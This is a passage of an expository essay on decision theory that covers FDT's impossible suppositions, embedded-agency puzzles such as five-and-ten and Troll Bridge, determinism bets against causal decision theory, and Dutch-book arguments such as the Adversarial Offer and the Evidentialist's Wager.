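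Another commenter thought none of this was necessary, since a person can hold ordinary views about what exists and still judge an act good because it belongs to the strategy that wins most often. Schmied asked how refusing could count as winning for an AI that comes into existence already facing the threat, since refusing leaves that AI worse off. The commenter is right that an updateless agent can be consistent without believing in other worlds. But consistency doesn't give the AI a reason to care about a strategy's average results when it already knows which result it will get.

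## Reasoning about impossible choices

An agent who follows FDT has to work out what would happen if her decision function returned "one box" and what would happen if it returned "both boxes". But a mathematical function can't return anything other than what it does, so at least one of her suppositions is impossible, just as it is impossible for 6,288 + 1,048 to be anything but 7,336. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a conditional about what would be the case if something impossible were true.

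Yudkowsky and Soares had no account of counterpossibles, but they considered this more a technical gap than a philosophical one. They pointed out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can treat both answers as open, while a follower of FDT who has nearly finished deliberating has a good idea which output is impossible.

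They also considered a question that involves nothing impossible: "What if I used a different function?" But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecast the output of the function the agent really has. To change the forecast, the agent must imagine that the predictor treated her real function as if it behaved like the other one, which is again impossible.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explained why this gap worried him. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, and they accept whatever follows from it. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If counterpossibles work this way, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

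His next worry was that the agent would violate the rules of probability. While supposing that her function returns a value other than its actual output, she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the function does not return that value. She would then be certain of some premises and also certain that one of their consequences is false.

Finally, it is unclear what an agent using FDT should hold fixed when she supposes that it recommends a different act. Suppose that FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. When she supposes that it recommends two-boxing instead, it is unclear whether she should also suppose that it still recommends paying the driver. If she shouldn't, she might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

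Schwarz didn't see why FDT needed an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which could be true, since there could be such agents.

### A program that takes the smaller bill

Alignment researchers encountered the same difficulty in programs that can prove facts about themselves. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it may learn what it will do. If it becomes certain that it won't take the $10, the conditional probabilities EDT needs to evaluate taking it are undefined (0/0).

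An agent that relies on proofs can do worse than get stuck. Suppose it spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It receives whichever bill it takes. Consider the sentence S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

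1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent finds it, and takes the $5 because 5 is more than 0.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent does get $5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if … then" sentence with a false "if" part counts as true.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own code.
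5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake. S is true, but only because the agent acts on it. Learning won't help, since the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have got. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S spurious. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* contrasts spurious proofs with "natural" ones, which establish what an act would have earned without first working out that the agent won't do it. That contrast is hard to define. One definition discussed in the notes has the awkward result that the standard axioms of arithmetic counterfactually imply both that they are consistent and that they aren't.

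Forum writers found a repair for simple cases, nicknamed "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. Then, as long as its axioms are consistent, it can never prove that it won't take the $10, so it can't prove S on that basis.

The repair doesn't cover a harder case called Troll Bridge. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent has almost no doubt about its axioms, so it should cross. But it can reason that if it had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only if its axioms were inconsistent, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross. Refusing would be reasonable if the agent thought its axioms were probably inconsistent, but it refuses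 however much it trusts them. Demski, who discusses the case in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, hoped for a way out but had not yet constructed one.

### What logical induction supplies

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) solved a related problem. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth probability 1. The paper's algorithm instead assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including claims about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities, and improves those probabilities over time. The paper proves that no efficiently computable strategy for betting against these probabilities can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

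Suppose two calculators are about to compute 678 × 987, as in Yudkowsky's example. Before anyone has done the multiplication, a reasoner that uses logical induction can assign sensible probabilities to the answers 669,186 and 669,168, and know that both calculators will show the same answer. An agent can likewise assign probabilities to its own possible decisions before it has finished deciding. Dai's updateless theory left such estimates to an unspecified subroutine, and logical induction is a good candidate for part of it.

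Logical induction doesn't tell the agent what would follow from an output it knows it won't produce. As the agent settles on a decision, the probability of the alternative falls toward zero, and its estimates for that alternative have less and less to support them. If it never takes the $10, no experience corrects a bad estimate of what the $10 is worth. Conditional probabilities also measure what an output is evidence for, while FDT's formula requires the agent to know what *depends* on its function. Three years later, *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant co-authored, still listed logical counterfactuals among the major open problems.

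### "Whatever function I have" and "this very function"

The most careful answer from a philosopher is Kocurek's, in the proceedings of the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium (2024). He disputes both halves of the objection, arguing that FDT usually doesn't need counterpossibles and that they are manageable when it does.

"If my decision algorithm recommended two boxes" has two readings. The *de dicto* reading is about whatever algorithm the agent has in the imagined situation. This situation is possible because she might have had a different algorithm. Schwarz suggested something close to this reading. The *de re* reading is about the particular function she actually has, and supposes that this very function had a different output. Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein all use the *de re* reading.

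Most people don't know which function describes their decision-making. Kocurek argues that an agent in that position has to take her uncertainty into account, and that only the *de dicto* reading does so. She might think she runs either f, which takes one box, or g, which takes both. She can then suppose that her algorithm recommends both boxes just by supposing that she runs g.

The readings coincide if she satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness, along with some modest assumptions. Write δ for the function she actually runs and δ̂ for whichever function she runs in the imagined case. The condition is:

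- P(δ̂ = δ, supposing that δ̂ recommends a) = P(δ̂ = δ, supposing that δ recommends a) = 1

The condition requires the agent to stay certain that she runs this function while supposing that it recommends something else. Kocurek thinks a human might meet it after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or by becoming so convinced of a decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. He finds it more plausible that artificial agents could meet it if they can read their own source code.

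Even an AI that has read its code and is certain of it can imagine having had different code when it supposes that it chose differently. Counterfactual Robustness requires the AI to remain certain of its code within that supposition too.

The *de dicto* reading also has a drawback. Kocurek says it arguably gives FDT's usual verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent had always had an algorithm that recommended the other choice, the predictor would probably have foreseen that choice. In the smoking lesion, a different algorithm wouldn't have changed whether the agent has the lesion. But the reading makes cooperation harder to justify in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because if one twin had a different algorithm, the other might have kept the old one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gets cooperation by having every instance of a function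 vary together, which is a claim about that particular function. On the *de dicto* reading, an agent would need a further reason to think the twins would still match, such as a programmer who gave them both the same code.

For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek first answers the worry about probabilities. If an agent supposes "A and not A", then A and not-A both seem to get probability 1, though their probabilities should add up to 1. He replies that the agent may use "not" in a nonstandard way in her own thinking, while the theorist who describes her uses it in the standard way. On her supposition, "A and not A" in her sense gets probability 1, but a contradiction in the theorist's sense still gets probability 0, so the theorist can describe her with ordinary, coherent probabilities.

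The same idea suggests that to make a counterpossible supposition is to shift the interpretation of one's terms. Kocurek favors this approach, which he developed partly with Ethan Jerzak. To suppose that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337, for example, an agent might let "+" stand for an operation that gives 7,337 for that pair and agrees with addition everywhere else. Such an operation is possible, so the supposition doesn't imply that there are round squares. To evaluate a counterpossible, she considers the pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make the "if" part true, and checks whether the rest is true there too.

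This deals well with Schwarz's worries about absurd consequences and incoherent probabilities, but it doesn't settle what to hold fixed. For example, when the agent reinterprets the name of her function so that it returns "both boxes", it is unclear whether the new interpretation also applies to the function the predictor computed. If it does, his forecast changes and she should take one box; otherwise she should take both. Kocurek accepts that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, and that he has no complete theory of how. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which ways of handling counterpossibles get them the most utility.

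Kocurek is a causal decision theorist. He did this work for FDT even though he rejects it, and he grants its verdicts only for the sake of argument.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

Causal decision theorists had the same kind of problem, which came from physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the distant past and the laws together determine what anyone will do. An agent who considers doing something else must therefore imagine a different past or different laws, although she can't causally influence either. McNamara observes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that it is easy to turn this into counterexamples to CDT.

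Arif Ahmed published two such cases, in 2013 and 2014. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a version of Ahmed's bet on the past in which you are certain of determinism and can raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, necessitates that you keep your arm down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
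| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Nothing you do affects yesterday or the laws, so under CDT you use the same probability p for P in both rows:

- Raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Keep down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your arm looks better by $9, whatever p is. Yet if you raise it, P is false and you lose $1. If you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. The $10 prize makes raising your arm look attractive, but you can't possibly win it. In this respect the case is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer could find the opaque box full if the predictor made a mistake.

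Ahmed's other case is a bet on the laws of nature. You are confident that L, a deterministic theory, states those laws. You can assert L or deny it, and you want to say something true. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if you had acted differently, the past would have been almost the same and a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws. Suppose L is true and you assert it. If you had denied L instead, a miracle would have made L false, so your denial would have been true. By this reasoning, denying L is never worse than asserting it, however good your evidence for L.

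Schwarz discussed these cases in *Decision-making under determinism*, four years before he published his report on FDT, and noticed that they can trouble evidential decision theorists too. Suppose you have strong evidence for L and for a description of the early universe that, together with L, entails that you will lower your arm. Lowering it signals that you accept both claims, and raising it signals that you reject at least one. If you raise your arm, at least one of the claims must be false, so your signal is guaranteed to be true. EDT therefore recommends rejecting what you have excellent reason to believe. An evidentialist can answer that anyone who raises her arm does signal a truth.

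As one solution, Schwarz considered evaluating acts without imagining situations in which the agent does them. The agent would take the two claims as given and still assign an outcome to raising her arm. But that outcome would include both her raising her arm and facts that entail she lowers it, and Schwarz asked how anyone could assign a value to a contradictory outcome. He had already encountered impossible suppositions, then, while trying to rescue CDT.

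### Elga's dilemma

Adam Elga turned the problem into a proof in "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist" (2022). Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets it out in full before replying. Let D be a deterministic theory in which you are confident. Let H say that the early universe was in a state that, under D, leads to your raising your hand. There are two decisions:

- **The bet on the laws.** Raising your hand pays off if D is true, and not raising it pays the same amount if D is false. It seems that you should raise it.
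- **The Newcomb problem.** You get a large prize if H is true, whatever you do, and a small extra prize for not raising your hand. A two-boxer doesn't raise it.

Write P₁ for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P₂ for those on the supposition that you don't. To raise it in the bet on the laws, you need P₁(D) > P₂(not D). To leave it down in the Newcomb problem, however small the extra prize, you need P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H). But:

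1. P₁(D) ≤ P₁(H), because if you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true.
2. P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H), as two-boxing requires.
3. P₂(H) ≤ P₂(not D), because if you don't raise your hand and H is true, D must be false.

So P₁(D) ≤ P₂(not D), which contradicts what the bet on the laws required. No single set of probabilities supports both choices.

The proof assumes that impossible combinations get no probability, even within a supposition, which FDT's supporters would find a familiar assumption. Suppose you are 90% confident in D and 50% confident in H, and you try to hold fixed everything you can't influence. Then, conditional on the supposition that you don't raise your hand, D and H must both be true with a probability of at least 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4. But D and H together entail that you *do* raise it, so an impossible combination would get a probability of at least 0.4. Someone willing to allow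 this could escape Elga's dilemma.

Fusco keeps the assumption and denies that an agent must use the same probabilities for both decisions. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Joyce adapted for Death in Damascus, those probabilities shift before the agent acts. In Fusco's illustration, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or ride a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you begin 75% confident that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so you become more confident that you will stay, and you do. In a Newcomb problem with the same two acts, someone has already paid you $20 if he expected you to stay, and there is $5 for you in Secaucus either way, so you go. You began both decisions with the same probabilities but finished with different ones, so a proof about a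 single set of probabilities doesn't show that you were irrational.

Fusco adds that facing both decisions at once is a new problem with its own payoffs, and it isn't a Newcomb problem. Her reply does make the Hoboken choice depend on how confident you are at the start that you will stay. Someone who starts out less than 60% confident would take the bus in both cases. Fusco prefers a version of the model in which an agent can accept worse prospects early in her deliberation to reach a better result at the end.

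Sandgren and Williamson (2020) argue in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that an agent should ignore outcomes she knows would break the laws of nature. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely. If she bets, she wins a $10,000 car if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the laws guarantee that she won't bet. Ordinary CDT values the bet at about $9,900. Under their Selective Causal Decision Theory, Simone excludes the impossible win and adjusts her probabilities to the remaining outcomes. The bet is then worth −$10, so she declines. In Ahmed's bet on the past, the same method values raising your arm at −$1 and keeping it down at $1.

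Some causal decision theorists hoped to preserve two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that they succeed. One problem case seems to be a predictor whom the laws of nature make infallible. If the agent rules out every outcome in which the predictor errs, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, which favors one-boxing.

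Kment accepts that causal decision theorists must give up some of their verdicts. He proposes that an agent evaluate her options by EDT on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine what she does, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the results, weighted by how probable she thinks each assumption is. This gives the right answer in the bet on the past. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT and worse by $1,000 under CDT. Under Kment's rule, she should therefore take one box if she thinks the chance that facts outside her influence determine her choice is more than about one in a thousand. Kment acknowledges that his theory departs from CDT in some Newcomb problems, and he rejects the unrestricted principle of dominance.

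Others changed the account of counterfactuals and left CDT's formula alone. Williamson and Sandgren (2021) argue in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that the standard account makes the laws too easy to break. Umeå University's announcement of an earlier seminar on the same work, *Law Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2020), lists three possible repairs, one of which uses impossible worlds. Dmitri Gallow, in "Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking", proposes an account on which the laws and the initial state of the universe would have been the same if you had chosen differently. Causal decision theorists want to say this, but the laws and that initial state together rule out the different choice, so anyone who says it has to limit what may be inferred from a supposition.

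### Turning the bets against FDT

FDT's supporters might regard all this as a problem for CDT alone. In a LessWrong post called *Betting on Logic*, a critic carried Ahmed's bet over to arithmetic. P now says that the Peano axioms, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, prove that the agent's algorithm returns "Bet 2". The payoffs copy Ahmed's, with Bet 1 in place of raising your arm:

| | The axioms prove "Bet 2" | They don't |
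|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

The critic started from Levinstein and Soares's description of FDT as structurally similar to CDT. A causal decision theorist treats the past and the laws of nature as beyond her control, so the critic argued that a follower of FDT should treat the axioms of arithmetic as beyond hers. "What could be more upstream?" the critic asked. Bet 1 is then better whether or not P is true, so the follower of FDT takes it and loses $1.

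Most readers who replied thought that FDT recommends Bet 2. They said the agent may not control the axioms, but what the axioms prove about an algorithm depends on what the algorithm does. When she supposes that her algorithm returns "Bet 1", she should also suppose that the axioms no longer prove that it returns "Bet 2". This fits FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares explain it, because a proof about a function is like a calculator that computes it. One reader added that no general rule could determine which mathematical facts change with an output, since that depends on the question being asked. The critic replied that FDT would then be uninteresting, because people could get whatever recommendations they wanted from it. The reader answered that a theory can be vague and rely on common sense without permitting every answer.

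The readers were right about this bet, but a version modeled on Ahmed's bet on the laws is harder. Suppose the agent must either assert or deny the Peano axioms, and wants to say something true. The axioms entail that her function returns "assert". If she supposes that it returns "deny" and lets the axioms become false, her denial is true, just like the denial of L. To avoid this, she has to hold the axioms fixed while changing what follows from them. She can do that only if her supposition leaves out some of its own logical consequences, which was Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities. A causal decision theorist who tries to hold both the past and the laws fixed faces the same choice.

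### Who had read whom

Few people on either side made this connection. Yudkowsky and Soares cited philosophers' work on counterpossibles and research on uncertainty about logical facts. Demski and Garrabrant cited Nozick, and Gibbard and Harper, but thought that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't work for programs like the one in the five-and-ten problem, because the agent needs to reason about logical impossibilities.

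Kocurek knows the literature on FDT well. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares, Levinstein and Soares, MacAskill, Schwarz's blog post, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. He does not cite *Embedded Agency* or *Logical Induction*, and he never mentions spurious proofs, although they arise for the kind of agent that he thinks needs counterpossibles. He also leaves out the debate over determinism. He lists Ahmed's book among works on EDT and its rivals, and a book by Kment among accounts of counterpossibles, but he does not cite Elga's paper or Fusco's.

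Fusco cites Levinstein and Soares only in a footnote listing work on unstable problems such as Death in Damascus, and her reply to Elga doesn't discuss FDT. Schwarz had written about both subjects, but when he explained his worries about FDT's impossible suppositions in 2018, he didn't mention that he had faced contradictory outcomes himself in 2014. A forum post by the *Betting on Logic* author did discuss Ahmed's bets and FDT together.

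## Two arguments for evidential reasoning that reached philosophy journals

Someone can argue for EDT over CDT using only conditional probabilities, which philosophers already use, without an account of impossible suppositions. Two papers published in philosophy journals in 2021 took this easier approach, although some of their authors work on risks from AI. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a sale in which a follower of CDT pays $1 for a box that is worth 75 cents on average. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she is fairly sure that CDT is right.

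### The Adversarial Offer

In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT get less than they might have, but they don't lose money. A causal decision theorist who expects an empty box won't pay more than $1,000 to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which she loses money even though she could have walked away with no loss. Other people would then have a reason to put her in that situation, so she couldn't dismiss it as something that never happens.

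Their case is the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right.

| Seller's prediction | In B1 | In B2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys B2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

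The box the buyer chooses contains money only if the seller was wrong. She receives $1 and gives away an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so her average profit is $0.25 per sale. A follower of EDT does the same calculation and declines to buy.

Under CDT, the buyer must use the probabilities he had before treating his own choice as evidence. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she predicted B1, B2 and neither. Then:

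- P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂
- P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more, and he expects at least $1.50 from that box. He buys it, expecting a profit of at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he takes his purchase as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is worth $0.75.

The seller doesn't need to predict the buyer's choice very accurately. A follower of CDT always buys a box, so the seller could guess the right one half the time by tossing a coin. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still expects at least $1.05 from one of the boxes, but the seller pays out only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average.

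Most people are predictable enough for that. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors. They mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Suppose the program paid $6 for each round it lost and collected $5 for each round it won. A causal decision theorist can always find a throw that seems at least as likely to win as to lose, so she accepts these odds. If she is as predictable as the program's average opponent, she loses about 79 cents per decided round.

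### Paying to avoid Tuesday

A causal decision theorist might object that an expected loss proves nothing, because the two theories calculate expectations differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added a version with a certain loss, known as a Dutch book, which is a series of deals that someone accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee that he loses money.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer faces the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. He knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. Since he is not yet making that choice on Monday, he forecasts its result as any observer would and expects to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both deals.

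A buyer who followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the trouble comes from the rule he will use on Tuesday. The seller doesn't need secret information either. An outsider can make the prediction and fill the boxes, so that the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer does.

Demski had already posted a different Dutch book on LessWrong, in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, whose original version uses Death in Damascus. A woman following CDT gives herself an even chance of surviving in either city. As she acts, she can give up 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if she lives. Her causal expected gain is half a unit, so she takes the bet. After she has acted, she treats her choice as evidence and is sure that she will die. She then accepts half a unit in return for promising to give up 3 if she lives. The payouts of 3 cancel, so she loses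 half a unit whether she lives or dies.

A commenter objected that adding a bet to an act can make that act the best option, which changes the problem. Demski suggested keeping the bets small, and in October 2020 posted a more general argument. In Newcomb's problem, suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance she will one-box (take only the opaque box), and that the predictor is 99% accurate. She gives the box a 1.98% chance of being full, so one-boxing is worth $19,800 under CDT, but conditional on one-boxing, she expects $990,000.

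1. Before she decides, a bookmaker offers her a contract. If she takes one box, he will pay her a thousandth of the amount by which its contents exceed $19,800, and she will pay him a thousandth of any shortfall. If she takes both boxes, the contract is void.
2. She values the contract at 0.01 × $970.20, or about $9.70, and gladly buys it for $2.
3. While she is deciding, she evaluates one-boxing causally. The contract now seems worth nothing if she takes one box, and it is void if she takes both.
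4. She therefore sells it back for $1, and has lost $1 whatever she chooses.

The argument works only if she thinks she might one-box. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, the contract is worthless to her and she never buys it. The Adversarial Offer does not require this uncertainty, because a buyer who is certain which box he will take has even more reason, by causal standards, to want the other one.

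The arguments also have different targets. Oesterheld and Conitzer list the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* among those that refuse the boxes. Demski attacked any theory whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, which could include FDT. Demski took the Dutch book as a constraint on any future account of logical counterfactuals, but didn't conclude that EDT is right, because it has trouble with Troll Bridge. Oesterheld and Demski had corresponded about their similar ideas, and Oesterheld linked to his paper under Demski's post, but the published paper doesn't cite the post.

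### What a causal decision theorist can say

The buyer could try to be unpredictable by tossing a coin to choose his box. If the seller can't foresee how it will land, he gains $0.50 on average. But under CDT, tossing the coin never ranks above both boxes. It ties with them only when they seem equally good, and the seller can break the tie by adding a cent to B1. She can also watch him and empty the boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause him a loss, so under CDT he shouldn't. And if he is a computer program whose code she has read, he can't surprise her.

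Other causal decision theorists allow only "ratifiable" acts, those that still look best under CDT once the agent is sure she will do them. None of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy one box, he prefers the other. If he is sure he will buy neither, he expects $3 in both and wants to buy. Joyce's method of deliberating until one's probabilities settle doesn't help either, since it leaves the buyer undecided between the boxes but still intent on buying one.

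A different defense of CDT in the Monday deal is that a rational person's preferences can change as her situation changes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this when some event explains the change. For example, a follower of CDT no longer gains by becoming a one-boxer once the predictor has scanned his brain. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The only change is that the buyer's future choice has become his present one. CDT's behavior in the Monday deal is therefore harder to excuse than anything it does in Newcomb's problem.

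He could avoid paying the $0.20 by following on Tuesday whatever policy CDT would have had him commit to on Monday, much as Meacham proposed. But in the original offer he has no earlier decision to go back to, so he still buys a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer also found that this repair makes later decisions depend on trivial earlier ones. Suppose a woman decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. On one reading of the repaired theory, she should take one box, but only because she had a decision to make before the scan.

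They had more hope for an agent who doesn't settle on exact probabilities. Such a buyer might consider a range of them, including some on which B1 is probably empty and some on which B2 is, and judge each option by its worst case. He then buys nothing. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more on every assignment of probabilities, so this approach keeps the part of CDT that its supporters care most about. But he turns down two bets of which at least one must win, and some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of such a pair.

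### The same case from inside philosophy

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells had published a very similar case in 2019, which Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge in a footnote. In The Frustrater, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in B if he expected her to take A, $100 in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. The boxes always contain $100 between them, so under CDT at least one has an expected value of $50 or more, and she takes a box instead of the envelope. The box she takes is usually empty.

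Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* tries to get beyond a clash of intuitions about cases by adding an earlier choice between two rooms. Room 1 contains $35, and Room 2 contains The Frustrater. A follower of CDT expects to do badly in Room 2, so she takes the $35, although she could have walked into Room 2 and picked up $40. Spencer says this violates the Guaranteed Principle, which forbids accepting a guaranteed amount if another course leads to a choice in which some option guarantees more. The Monday deal violates it too, since the buyer accepts a loss of $0.20 when he could have guaranteed losing nothing.

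Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replied that the envelope appeals to people because it is safe. He uses a version of CDT that allows for risk aversion. It counts the worst outcome in full and weights each improvement on it by, for example, p² instead of p, where p is the probability of doing at least that well. An agent who thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and 25% likely for each box, then values a box at $31.25, so she takes the $40 in the envelope. If she deliberates until her probabilities settle, and the predictor is 90% accurate, she ends up about 85% confident that she will take the envelope, so she can enter Room 2 without fear.

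Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer, and his remedy is much weaker there. With the same weights, a buyer who is sure he will buy one of the boxes but undecided between them values each purchase at −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so he declines. But as he leans toward declining, he becomes more confident that both boxes contain $3, and buying looks attractive again. If the seller's errors are evenly spread, the buyer's probabilities settle with him still about 95% likely to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer also stipulate that their buyer is risk-neutral, so Solomon would have to say that such a person is irrational or that there is nothing wrong with buying the box.

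Causal decision theorists can also deny that losing money shows that someone is irrational. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a case with several choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT, and says that one can find such a case for almost any pair of theories. Oesterheld and Conitzer had granted something close to this, but answered that being poorer than a rival is different from voluntarily losing money one could have kept.

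There are Dutch books against evidential decision theorists too. Conitzer himself published one in 2015, based on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3 on waking, while "halfers" give it 1/2. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin, 2020) constructs one against thirders who follow CDT. Christopher Hitchcock had already constructed one against halfers who do, so followers of CDT are vulnerable whichever probability they assign. Korzukhin argues that this is because CDT lets the value of outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence her decision, which is also the problem in Ahmed's bet on the past.

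Gerard Rothfus generalized the complaint about changing one's mind. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, every theory that meets two attractive conditions is inconsistent over time under the same assumptions that make CDT and EDT look inconsistent. If he is right, the Monday deal counts less against CDT in particular. His result doesn't obviously help CDT with the original Adversarial Offer, in which the buyer makes only one choice.

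### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and his co-authors ask what to do if you can't tell which decision theory is right. In their example, Moral Newcomb, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected you to take only B, and is otherwise empty. Each dose saves a life.

- EDT: taking B alone is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and taking both is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, so one-boxing is better by 8.8.
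- CDT: taking both is better by 1, whatever is in B.

If you give EDT a probability of only 1% and weight each theory's verdict by its probability, one-boxing gains 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives and loses 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives, so you should take both boxes.

Other people might reason as you do and face similar problems, perhaps in the distant future or on other planets. You have no effect on them, so they make no difference under CDT. Under EDT, your one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too and save more lives. Each such person raises the stakes under EDT if you care about those lives, though a selfish agent could ignore them.

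Each exact duplicate would add another 8.8 lives. If your one-boxing makes someone else only one percentage point more likely to one-box, that person adds 0.088 lives. The table shows roughly how many people there must be before you should one-box. MacAskill and colleagues work out the row for 1%.

| Your probability for EDT | Exact duplicates, counting you | Others whose choice yours shifts by 1% |
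|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 1,025 |
| 0.1% | 114 | 11,253 |
| One in a million | 114,000 | 11.4 million |

They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Even the last row would then require only one person in about 900 million to be slightly like you.

The argument assumes that people should hedge between decision theories, as they do between guesses about the weather. To support this, MacAskill and his co-authors imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. It costs $5, and you will forget its contents as soon as you have chosen. Whichever theory is true, it implies that you should save the $5 and do what it recommends. But refusing to buy the book seems reckless when lives are at stake. MacAskill and his co-authors also report an experiment in which people were more likely to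 one-box when EDT's stakes were higher.

Hedging leads to a regress, though, because you need a second theory to tell you how to hedge, and you should be uncertain about that one too. Someone might also reject hedging and act on the theory she thinks most likely. MacAskill and his co-authors have no solution to this, so they argue only that *if* you should hedge, you should usually follow EDT.

### Whose lives count for how much?

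Hedging also requires a common scale. This is a serious problem in ethics, because we have no way to tell how many units of a utilitarian's good equal one unit of a Kantian's wrong. MacAskill and his co-authors think decision theories are easier to compare. EDT and CDT can assign the same value to a life, even though they disagree about which probabilities to use.

A critic could object that using one scale for EDT and CDT biases the comparison. A similar bias can arise between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism. If we set their scales so that they agree about a world with one person in it, far more is at stake on the total view in any crowded world, so it always outweighs the average view.

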